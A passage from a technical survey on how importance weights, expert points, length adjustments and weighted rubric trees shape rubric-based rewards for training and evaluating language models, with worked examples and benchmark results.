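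Training uses direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes two responses. The one with the higher total is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Training ignores the size of the gap between the totals, so the importance numbers have an effect only if they change which response has the higher total.

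The exact importance numbers probably seldom change which response scores higher. In the examples that Viswanathan and colleagues print, they run from 75 to 100. A question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service has five items, weighted 100 for explaining the effect, 90 for logical flow, 80 for covering several effects, and 75 each for relevance and concision. With weights in that range and all-or-nothing scores, Z would always beat X on the bicarbonate question, because X's two criteria could contribute at most 200 and Z's four at least 300. Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable response as one that satisfies every item, but their average, like the tiers, lets a response make up for a missed item.

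Viswanathan and colleagues set one weight by hand. In early experiments, some policies wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then gave every checklist an item that requires the response to address the request directly and match its tone, and they set that item's importance to 100.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied all the constraints of a prompt 75.3% of the time on FollowBench, a test of instruction following, up from 71.4%. On InFoBench, a similar test, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on the same judge's overall ratings, without a checklist, gave 70.3% and 76.1%. This is good evidence for checklists, but not for the importance numbers, because Viswanathan and colleagues report no run with equal weights.

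### Comparing criteria two at a time

Yang and colleagues doubt that a language model can weigh a whole list of criteria at once. They cite evidence that models give inconsistent numerical ratings, and that when a model rates several qualities together, its earlier answers influence later ones. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), gives the model the easier task of repeatedly judging which of two criteria should count for more.

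The model receives the user's prompt, the full rubric and one pair of criteria, and picks one of the pair or neither. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, ICW presents each pair in both orders and accepts a preference only if the two answers match. K criteria require K(K − 1) questions, or 42 for the bicarbonate rubric.

The answers go into a table A with one row and one column per criterion. If criterion i beats criterion j, the entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed ratio α, such as 2, and the mirror entry aⱼᵢ is 1/α. Undecided pairs get a 1. The weights w are the solution of

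Aw = λw

with the largest possible λ, scaled to add up to 1. In mathematical terms w is the principal eigenvector of A. Each criterion's weight is proportional to the sum of its row's entries, each multiplied by the weight of the criterion in that column. A win over a heavy criterion therefore adds more than a win over a light one.

Suppose the model compares three criteria from the example and ranks the dose (B) above the reason for it (C), and both above the remark about severity (E). With α = 2, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. They cannot match all the comparisons exactly, because if B counts twice as much as C, and C twice as much as E, then B should count four times as much as E, but the fixed ratio for each comparison is two.

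The consistency check measures this kind of mismatch. When weights exist that reproduce every comparison, λ equals K, and otherwise it is larger. ICW computes

CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

and divides it by the average CI of random tables of the same size. The mathematician Thomas Saaty, who developed this procedure in the 1970s, put that average at 0.58 for three criteria. In the example λ is 3.054, so CI is 0.027 and the ratio is 0.05. Now suppose the model contradicts itself, ranking B above C, C above E and E above B. Then λ is 3.5 and the ratio jumps to 0.43. The weights become equal, because each criterion has won once and lost once.

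If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again, given its earlier answers and reasons. ICW keeps the new table only if it is more consistent. A low threshold will also trigger a repeat for some sound rankings, because the fixed ratio makes even a perfect ranking of three or more levels look slightly inconsistent. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights still preserve the order in such cases.

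On the full bicarbonate rubric, X's lead over Z depends on α. Suppose the comparisons reproduce the tiers, with the pitfall ranked level with the important criteria. At α = 2, an essential criterion gets about 1.82 times the weight of an important one, and X scores 0.441 to Z's 0.439. At α = 3, X scores 0.535 to Z's 0.361. The model's judgments are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of α determines how strongly GRPO favours X.

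Yang and colleagues tested several weighting methods on six sets of response pairs in which the preferred response is known. All the methods used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 supplied the importance judgments. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, counting each tie as half.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers, asked once | Numbers, averaged over repeats | Tiers of Gunjal and colleagues | ICW |
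|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Mean | 73.0 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.7 |

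Numbers that the model wrote in a single pass were barely better than equal weights, which casts doubt on the importance scores in checklists. Coarse tiers did better, and averaging repeated numbers did about as well as tiers. ICW ranked first on every benchmark. When Yang and colleagues put all the pairs into a single question, ICW's JudgeBench accuracy fell to 75.8%, below equal weights, so asking about each pair separately seems to help.

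ICW had an advantage in this test because Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. They report that ICW still led on average across four benchmarks at every α they tried from 2 upwards. Ties may also explain part of the gain over equal weights, because two responses that satisfy the same number of criteria tie under equal weights, while unequal weights often separate them. If 10% of pairs tied and the weights then picked the right response in 65% of those, accuracy would rise by 1.5 points even if no essential criterion ever outweighed a group of minor ones.

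Yang and colleagues also used ICW in their GRPO runs. The runs took real user prompts from WildChat, with eight responses per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and style-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Policy | Test | Before training | Equal weights | Averaged numbers | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
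| | Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| | Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| | Arena-Hard | 72.3 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 75.2 |

ICW beat equal weights by 1.0 to 4.5 points here, and by 2.0 to 3.3 on BiGGen Bench. It won with all three policies, so pure luck is unlikely, although the results have no error bars. These gains are surprisingly large given how little the weights improved the judge's accuracy. With GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, ICW picked the preferred response only about 1 point more often than equal weights did, averaged over the six benchmarks, and on ResearchQA it did slightly worse.

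One reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 also graded the trained policies. This gives a policy trained with GPT-4.1's importance tiers an advantage over one trained with equal weights. Human graders, or a model from another company, would have made a better test.

### Why the two studies disagree

Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from importance labels, while Yang and colleagues found a clear benefit from importance weights. Differences in what they tested explain most of this conflict. Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels from the text the judge read, but the judge could still treat some criteria as more important than others. Yang and colleagues changed the weights in a sum, where a criterion's weight alone determines its importance.

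The weights in ICW also reflect more than importance, because Yang and colleagues instruct the model to rank a criterion lower if it duplicates another, is vague or restates the whole task. Part of the gain may therefore come from less double counting. Tiers don't prevent double counting, since two copies of an essential criterion both get a weight of 1.0.

Subject matter may also play a part. Yang and colleagues trained on everyday requests, where a general model can rank a correct answer above a friendly closing. They warn that the model may lack the knowledge to compare criteria in healthcare. HealthBench also adds up points across many criteria, so a policy that satisfies as many as possible can score well even if its training reward did not account for their importance. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare whole responses, and a judge can decide the comparison on one serious error.

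The tiers column in Yang and colleagues' accuracy table comes closest to directly testing tiers in a weighted sum. Tiers beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. But the benchmarks used fixed pairs of responses, and Yang and colleagues did not use tiers in their training runs. Neither study trained one policy on a tiered sum and another on a plain average of the same verdicts.

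## Point values assigned by experts

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of ICW, that a general language model may know too little medicine to rank medical criteria. OpenAI avoided this problem in HealthBench, its test of medical answers, by having physicians write the criteria and set the points. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties contributed.

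Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one of its 5,000 conversations. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts 49,184 criteria that a clinician wrote for a single conversation. Another 8,053 are repeats of 34 general "consensus" criteria, which cover critical behaviors on which physicians strongly agree. Together, the two groups average about 11 criteria per conversation.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, illustrates the scale of −10 to 10 points with a patient who is nervous about starting insulin. A response gains 7 points for giving safety monitoring instructions and 5 for explaining why she needs insulin. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for using needlessly technical language.

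*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. *GAPS* builds its own rubrics from clinical guidelines, which makes the criteria easier to defend. But guidelines can show that a recommendation is correct without establishing whether it should earn 4 points or 8.

### Scoring the bicarbonate question

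A response's HealthBench score is

s = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ₊ wⱼ

where Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive points only.

In the bicarbonate rubric, the positive points add up to 22. Response X earns 10 points for the formula and the dose, then loses 1 for omitting the risks of rapid overcorrection, so it scores 9/22. Y scores 7/22 and Z scores 11/22. X's score equals the group mean, so its advantage is 0, while Y gets −1.22 and Z gets +1.22. GRPO would reinforce Z but not X, even though X is the only response with a usable dose.

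GPT-4o assigned these points, and a physician might well have given the dose (B) the maximum of 10 instead of 5. X would then score 14/27 and Z 11/27. X scores higher than Z whenever A and B together are worth more than 12 points. A 10-point scale leaves plenty of room for that, but only if the physician considers the minor criteria's combined points.

### Negative points and clipping

Suppose a physician adds criterion H, worth −10, for recommending the full 780 mEq in the first four hours. X, Y and Z don't recommend this, so their scores stay the same. Now consider two worse responses. The first only tells the doctor to consult a specialist, and it loses 1 point for not mentioning the risks. The second says that the acidosis is severe and recommends all 780 mEq without explanation. It earns 2 points for noting the severity, but loses 10 under H and 1 for not mentioning the risks.

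| | X | Referral | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9/22 | −1/22 | −9/22 |
| Advantage | +1.27 | −0.09 | −1.18 |
| Score, clipped at 0 | 9/22 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage after clipping | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

With clipping, GRPO discourages the referral exactly as much as the overdose.

HealthBench avoids this problem because, according to Inspect Evals, it clips only the average over all conversations, so the score for one conversation can be negative. If a model scores 11/22 in one conversation and −9/22 in another, its average is 1/22, or about 0.05. Clipping each conversation first would raise the average to 0.25, because the negative score would count as 0. A developer who turns the formula into a training reward has to decide whether to clip, and at which level. *RAR²*, which trains policies on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with the rubrics' own weights, doesn't clip.

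There is also a way to avoid negative rewards without losing information. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning, describe a "min-normalized" score:

s′ = (Σ wⱼcⱼ + N) / (Σ₊ wⱼ + N)

N is the total size of the penalties, here 11. X now scores 20/33, the referral 10/33 and the overdose 2/33. Because the formula only adds one constant and divides by another, the GRPO advantages within a group are the same as for the unclipped scores. The result is also the same as rewording every fault as a mistake to avoid, which is how Gunjal and colleagues handled pitfalls. In the original seven-criterion rubric, for example, both methods change X's score from 9/22 to 10/23. Akyürek and colleagues use this version to compare categories of criteria, because in some conversations a category contains only faults and the standard formula would divide by zero.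 For their main results, they keep the HealthBench formula and clip the average.

Positive points can offset even the largest penalty on the scale. A response that recommends an overdose but also states the formula, shows the steps, interprets the base deficit and discusses the patient's data would earn 13 points and lose 11, scoring 2/22, above the referral. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which any safety-critical error sets the score to zero. The overdose response would then score zero however good its explanation, but so would the referral, which earns no positive points.

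### The emphasis across axes

HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five axes. The descriptions below follow *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), and the shares come from Inspect Evals.

| Axis | What its criteria check | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the answer includes all the essential information | 39% |
| Accuracy | Whether it is correct and signals uncertainty where evidence is unclear | 33% |
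| Context awareness | Whether it fits the user's role, region and earlier messages, and asks for missing details | 16% |
| Communication quality | Whether it is clear, well structured and suitably technical | 8% |
| Instruction following | Whether it does what the user asked, in the requested format | 4% |

Each physician decided what a good answer to one conversation should contain, and the 39% share for completeness is a by-product of thousands of such decisions. This does little harm in a test, because anyone can look up the score for each axis separately. But when a developer adds up the same points to make a reward, the shares set how much each axis counts in training. The model encounters about five completeness criteria for every communication criterion, so it has many more ways to raise its reward by adding material than by expressing it well.

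These are shares of criteria, and the shares of points could differ. If accuracy criteria carried 18% more points on average than completeness criteria, the two axes would have equal weight. The little evidence on points suggests that completeness is not lightly weighted. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, most penalties of 8 to 10 points were on completeness criteria. The best commercial models incurred 34 to 42 of these penalties across the benchmark, and smaller open and Japanese models incurred 74 to 95. Many of these penalties are presumably for leaving out something vital.

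The mix of conversations also affects what training emphasizes. About 22% of them concern global health, meaning care in settings with different resources, while 10% concern emergency referrals and 7% the right level of detail. Doubling every point value in the emergency conversations would not give them more emphasis, because the formula divides each score by the conversation's own total. A developer would instead have to show the policy those conversations more often, or multiply their contribution to the update after computing the advantages.

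*MBABench-2.0*, the spreadsheet test, sets its emphasis deliberately by fixing the weight of each category. When a criterion doesn't apply to a task, the other criteria in its category take on its weight, so the category's share stays the same. HealthBench lets the balance change from one conversation to the next. A physician can therefore treat one question as mainly about accuracy and another as mainly about tone, but nobody controls the overall balance.

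### Choosing a level before a number

Akyürek and colleagues had 182 legal and financial professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks and assign each criterion points, also on a scale from −10 to 10. To make the numbers more consistent, they asked each expert to choose one of six levels first and then a number within it. "Critically important" criteria, which a response must meet to address the question adequately, get 8 to 10 points. "Important" criteria get 4 to 7 and "slightly important" ones get 1 to 3. Three matching negative levels cover faults.

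The levels narrow the choice of point values, but experts who agree on every item's level can still rank two responses differently. Suppose two experts agree that A and B are critically important, C, D and F important, and E slightly important. Before the penalty that both responses incur, X could earn 16 to 20 points and Z 13 to 24. If one expert picks the top of the highest level and the bottom of the others, X leads by 20 to 13. If the other picks the bottom of the highest level and the top of the others, Z leads by 24 to 16.

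Experts may not use the full scale. In a rubric that Akyürek and colleagues print for a question about a bank's liquidity, the first four criteria are worth 10 points each and the next four are worth 7 each. Both values are the highest in their levels. If experts commonly choose the top value in a level, the point values are close to importance tiers chosen by a human. Akyürek and colleagues also found that legal experts used the extremes of the scale more often than financial experts did.

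*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigns points from −5 to 5 to 2,593 criteria for testing AI-written research reports. Its experts have strong science or engineering backgrounds but are not necessarily specialists in the topic. One expert writes the prompt and rubric, a second reviews them until both experts are satisfied, and a third makes final changes. The paper calls criteria worth 4 or 5 points in either direction mandatory, but the score is an ordinary weighted sum, so a report can fail a mandatory criterion and make up the points elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps in the essentials or a sound report that lacks polish.

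### How far experts agree on points

Figures on expert agreement in these projects mostly measure whether experts agree that a response meets a criterion, not how many points the criterion should be worth. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes physicians' judgments of whether responses met criteria. The physicians never proposed their own points, so the data don't show whether they would have chosen the same ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions of the same kind.

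In a study by Akyürek and colleagues, a second expert read each criterion and decided whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. The reported 93.9% agreement between experts does not cover point values, because a lawyer could accept a criterion and still think that it deserved 3 points instead of 9. When two experts marked the same responses, their verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review process in *ResearchRubrics* probably improves the weights, but it produces one agreed number per criterion and no independent ratings to compare.

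*CLR-voyance* (2026) let clinicians reorder and edit criteria that an AI had written about hospital patients, but its software did not let them change the points. Two groups of specialists both moved clinical content to the top. Spine specialists marked 16.9% of the criteria as not relevant, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, while obesity specialists marked 6.0%.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* comes closest to a direct test. It reports a weak correlation of .20 between experts' weights and ratings from a panel of five personas played by GPT-5.5, such as a cardiologist and an emergency medical director for a task about ambulance care. The result therefore measures disagreement between human experts and a language model, and the model may be the one that is wrong. The ratings were also coarse, because each persona only voted on whether a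 criterion was essential.

The same study also shows how far other criteria can compensate for failing an essential one. Across the 60 expert-written rubrics, a response that failed only the criterion worth the fewest points among those most of the panel considers essential would keep 95% of the available score on average. The bicarbonate rubric is short, so failing B alone would leave 18/23, or 78%.

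Disagreement about points might matter less than it seems. Suppose two experts assign positive points to the same criteria, the criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable, and both experts' points have a standard deviation of v times their mean. If the two sets of points correlate at c, the resulting totals correlate at

(1 + cv²) / (1 + v²)

For the bicarbonate rubric, v is about 0.42. Even if c were only 0.20, the totals would correlate at 0.88. Two experts could therefore disagree about most of the points and still rank most responses in a similar order, for much the same reason that equal weights do well. They may still order close pairs such as X and Z differently, and large penalties can also make their totals diverge.

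Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues don't use expert point values in training. They merge HealthBench criteria about health data into 29 reusable ones and count each relevant criterion as +1 or −1. Because their method changes both the criteria and the weights, its results can't show how much the doctors' point values helped.

### Adjusting scores for length

Physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 0.16 on the full test. The physicians' lower score is more likely due to busy doctors writing short answers, which satisfy few criteria, than to worse medical advice.

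In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report published with that model, OpenAI acknowledges that HealthBench can reward length, and that a developer could lengthen answers just to raise the score. OpenAI therefore began reporting an adjusted score:

adjusted score = score − b × (L − 2,000) / 500

L is the response's length in characters, and b is the penalty, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, for every 500 characters above 2,000. Responses shorter than 2,000 characters receive a bonus at the same rate. OpenAI estimated b by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed with length. For HealthBench, b is 2.99.

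| Model | Mean length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last, so comparisons that omit the adjustment need some caution. For example, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives its medical model an unadjusted score of 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations. This is the highest score among the models the report compares. On that set b is 3.92, so a model whose answers averaged 4,000 characters would lose 15.7 points.

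The penalty is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a separate test of requests from clinicians, and 0.20 for the subset scored on consensus criteria. This difference may mean that extra length raises scores mainly through the criteria written for single conversations. However, the models in the table already score 94 to 96 on the consensus subset before adjustment, so longer answers have little left to gain there.

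*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) has evidence against the explanation that judges simply like long answers, which would mean the points were not at fault. Among answers to the same question, the median rank correlation between length and score ranged from .60 to .74 across six judges. Yet one model's answers averaged 0.875 at about 230 characters, while another's averaged 0.868 at about 520. If the judges had rewarded length itself, the second model should have scored much higher. They apparently rewarded the criteria that an answer covered, and fuller answers to the same question were usually longer.

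The length effect comes largely from the design of the rubric. Physicians give points for each item a good answer should contain but rarely deduct any for taking up the reader's time. The length adjustment accounts for that time afterward, and the length at which the adjustment is zero is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI uses 2,000 characters, whereas *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses the median length of ten models' answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardized cases.

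*MDIA* (2026), a system of cooperating medical agents, added explicit length targets in response to the length penalty in HealthBench Professional. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which cuts the penalty by 4.7 points. Its developers did not aim for the shortest possible answers, because those under 2,000 characters had the lowest rubric scores.

*InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional adjusts each response's score for length before averaging and clips only the final mean. A developer could apply the same length penalty to each response's training reward. The 2,000-character zero point would then cancel out within a rollout group, leaving only the penalty per character.

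A length penalty at the HealthBench rate would barely change the incentives in the bicarbonate example. One point out of 22 is worth 4.5 on the 100-point scale, which would offset the penalty for 760 extra characters. Z would have to be more than 1,520 characters longer than X for X to score higher. Even in a rubric with 60 positive points, one point would offset the penalty for about 280 characters, or several short sentences. The penalty would discourage padding that satisfies no criterion, but a policy would still gain reward by adding almost any minor remark listed in the rubric.

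## Weighted rubric trees

A physician who assigns 10 points to the dose criterion still has to check the total weight of the minor criteria. A rubric tree caps that total, as the fixed category weights of *MBABench-2.0* do. The tree's author divides the reward among a few broad branches, then divides each branch's share among smaller branches, and so on down to single criteria, the leaves of the tree.

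### From leaves to a score

The judge evaluates only the leaves. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores of its children, which are the leaves or smaller branches directly below it. This repeats up the tree until the top node, the root, has a score, which is the reward.

A weight in a tree is relative to the weights of its siblings, the other children of the same parent. A weight of 3 is a large share if the siblings weigh 1 each and a small one if they weigh 10 each. To find how much a leaf counts overall, take each node on the path from the root to the leaf, divide its weight by the total weight of that node and its siblings, and multiply the results:

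path weight = (share of branch) × (share of sub-branch) × … × (share of leaf)

The path weights of all the leaves add up to 1.

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has a decision branch containing the formula (A) and the dose (B), and an explanation branch containing the other five criteria (C to G). Each branch has a weight of 1/2, divided equally among its criteria. A and B have path weights of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 each, and C to G have 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 each. X satisfies the whole decision branch and scores 0.5. Y scores 0.3 and Z scores 0.4. The advantages are +1.22 for X, −1.22 for Y and 0 for Z, so GRPO reinforces X, the only response that names a dose. Z scored highest under both the default tiers and the rubric's own points.

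A flat list with weights of 1/4 for A and B and 1/10 for the rest would give the same scores. The tree is therefore a way of choosing weights, and it allows compensation like any other weighted sum. A response that stated the formula and satisfied the whole explanation branch, but recommended no dose, would score 0.75, well above X's score.

### Adding criteria and moving them

The difference between a tree and a flat list appears when the rubric changes. Suppose the author adds an eighth criterion about repeating the blood tests, and Y and Z satisfy it but X does not.

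| Rubric | Share of A and B | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, seven criteria | 2/7 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Flat list, eight criteria | 2/8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Tree, seven criteria | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Tree, eight criteria | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In the tree, the new criterion takes weight only from the other explanation criteria, so the weight of the decision branch doesn't change. Even if the author added fifty more explanation criteria, Z would still score below X, because the explanation branch contributes at most 0.5 and Z fails G.

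Splitting a criterion still changes the weights within its branch. If the author splits B into three leaves, the dose's share of the reward rises from 1/4 to 3/8 and the formula's falls to 1/8. Putting the three parts under a new node for B avoids this. Each part gets 1/12, and no other weight changes.

The tree also introduces a new problem, because the scores depend on how the author sorts the criteria into branches. Criterion C, the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, could just as well belong with the decision. If the author moves it there, X scores 0.33, Y 0.38 and Z 0.54, and X is last again. Both arrangements seem defensible, but GRPO would reinforce X under the original one and discourage it under the new one.

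### PaperBench

The best-known rubric trees are those of PaperBench, in which an AI agent has to write code that reproduces the results of a machine learning paper. Starace and colleagues built one tree for each of 20 papers from a 2024 conference, dividing requirements until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. Two research engineers drafted each tree, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors checked it. Each tree took many tens of hours.

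The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in all, with between 69 and 1,963 per tree and a median of 192. Starace and colleagues set every weight by hand, based on how important the node is relative to its siblings, not how difficult it is. They concede that other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

In the largest tree, 1,815 leaves check that particular experiments ran, 126 check the code, and only 22 check whether the results match the paper's. In a flat list with equal weights, those 22 would make up about 1% of the score, even though the goal is to match the results. In a tree, the rubric writers can give them whatever share they think right.

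One tree covers a paper on functional reward encodings (FRE), a method for training agents before their task is known. One path through it runs as follows:

- the necessary methods have been implemented (weight 3)
- the FRE model architecture
- the encoder-decoder network
- the encoder network
- a leaf requiring the encoder to rescale the reward and sort it into 32 bins (weight 1)

A leaf's path weight depends on the weights of the siblings at each level of its path. Suppose the first branch has 3/10 of the weight at its level, the next three nodes have 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2 at theirs, and the leaf is one of four equal siblings. Its path weight is then 3/10 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/160, nearly three times the 1/437 it would get in a flat list of the tree's 437 leaves. Doubling the first branch's weight from 3 to 6 would raise its share to 6/13 and multiply the path weight of every leaf below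 it by about 1.5. Setting weights only among siblings makes a big rubric manageable, since nobody can sensibly compare 437 numbers with one another, but one poor choice near the root affects hundreds of leaves.

Starace and colleagues also tested giving the judge a shallower tree. They merged each branch below a chosen depth into a single item, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. They tried this on one attempt at replicating a paper whose full tree has 361 leaves.

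| Items the judge scored | Replication score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 0.27 |
| 361 | 0.25 |

The judge gave much higher scores when the whole rubric was merged into one item than when it checked the leaves. This is a reason for caution about the single overall ratings that did well in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, although raising every score in a rollout group by the same amount would not change the advantages. The comparison covers only one submission, but Starace and colleagues saw other cases in which merging worked badly. Stopping at 30 items cut the cost of judging tenfold.

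Cost is probably one reason such trees are used for evaluation, as in PaperBench, rather than for training. Judging one submission in full cost about $66 in 2025, so judging a rollout group of 16 would have cost over $1,000 per prompt. Shan and Shao name no weighted tree in their table of training methods, though some labels are too brief to be sure. Trees with only two levels do appear in training.

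### The category-balanced reward

Tyagi and colleagues point out that a flat weighted sum treats categories fairly only if they contain similar numbers of criteria. Their alternative first computes a score for each category, then averages the categories:

R = (1/K) Σₖ (1/Wₖ) Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

The inner sum runs over the criteria in category k, Wₖ is their total weight, and K is the number of categories in the prompt's rubric. This is a two-level tree with equal weights at the top and human-assigned weights at the bottom. If the decision and explanation branches are the categories and the rubric's points are the weights, X scores 0.50, Y 0.31 and Z 0.46.

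The formula discards some of what the human weights express. If a category contains a single criterion, wⱼ equals Wₖ and the two cancel, so a weight of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 5. Tyagi and colleagues' own dataset of questions about images has six categories and a median of seven criteria per question, so single-criterion categories are probably common. Style makes up 2.8% of the criteria and has the lowest average weight, 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet if a question has one style criterion and three other categories, style determines a quarter of the reward. Unequal category weights would fix this, at the price of another set of numbers to choose. (Tyagi and colleagues trained policies on this reward as a baseline for a method that changes the weights during training, which a later section covers.)

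### Fixed and generated branch weights

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used unequal branch weights in training and tested two ways of setting them. The policies are agents that use tools, such as programs that search the web or manage files, and the training aims to make them safer without making them useless. Each rubric has up to four branches: whether the agent chose safe tools, whether it passed safe inputs (arguments) to them, whether its final response was safe, and whether it was helpful. A branch's score is the weighted average of its yes-or-no criteria, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused.

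The branch weights depend on the type of task. As shares of the total, for a rubric that uses all the branches, they are:

| Task | Number in training set | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 0% |
| Sensitive | 235 | 29% | 24% | 18% | 29% |
| Benign | 118 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 67% |

Some criteria are non-negotiable, and violating one replaces the branch's score with a penalty. The reward is therefore not a pure weighted tree.

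Loye and colleagues compared fixed branch weights with weights chosen by GPT-5.1, which also wrote the rubrics. They trained three models with GRPO, using eight attempts per task. Fixed weights gave safety scores that were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, averaged over four benchmarks. On a test of ordinary tool use, the difference ranged from 1.0 point in favor of generated weights to 0.8 in favor of fixed ones. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Loye and colleagues say they selected the fixed weights using this same experiment, which may bias the comparison in favor of those weights. The result suggests that a developer can use one sensible set of branch weights instead of generating new ones for every prompt.

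Removing a branch had a larger effect. With all four branches, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, scored 84.1% on safety and 79.5% on tool use. Removing the response branch lowered its safety score by 12.0 points, and removing the tool-use branch lowered it by 5.7. Removing the helpfulness branch lowered its tool-use score by 2.1 points.

Surprisingly, removing the argument branch raised the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. This branch has only 8% of the weight on harmful tasks, which make up 85% of the training set, but removing it changed the safety score about as much as removing the tool-use branch, which has 50%. Part of the difference may be random variation between runs. Even so, a branch's assigned weight looks like a poor guide to its effect on training.

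RUBAS lowered the average risk on the safety benchmarks more than the alternatives that left the model working properly, including a simple rule-based reward. On Qwen3-8B, the risk fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with RUBAS and to 24.2% with the rule-based reward. But none of the alternatives was a flat sum of the same criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tree itself helped.

### Criteria that depend on one another

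A tree groups criteria but does not make credit for one depend on meeting another. Z earns credit for explaining why the first dose should be partial (C) even though it never recommends a first dose (B). Moving C next to B changes how much C is worth, but Z still gets the credit. Starace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in PaperBench. They order the children of each node so that later requirements build on earlier ones, but the trees don't specify which earlier requirements a leaf depends on. They suggest dependency graphs as a possible solution.

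Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, built such a graph for training. Their method, GEAR, links a parent criterion to a child criterion that depends on it. (Parents here are ordinary criteria with verdicts of their own, unlike the branches of a tree.) If the response fails the parent, the child keeps only a fraction λ of its credit:

| Link | λ | Example of parent | Example of child |
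|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Wrongly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |

The judge first gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1. GEAR then works through the graph from parents to children and computes an adjusted score q for each criterion:

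qᵢ = pᵢ × Πⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

The product runs over the parents of criterion i. Each parent with a score of 0 multiplies the product by λ, and a parent with a score of 1 leaves it unchanged. The reward is the usual weighted sum with q in place of the verdicts.

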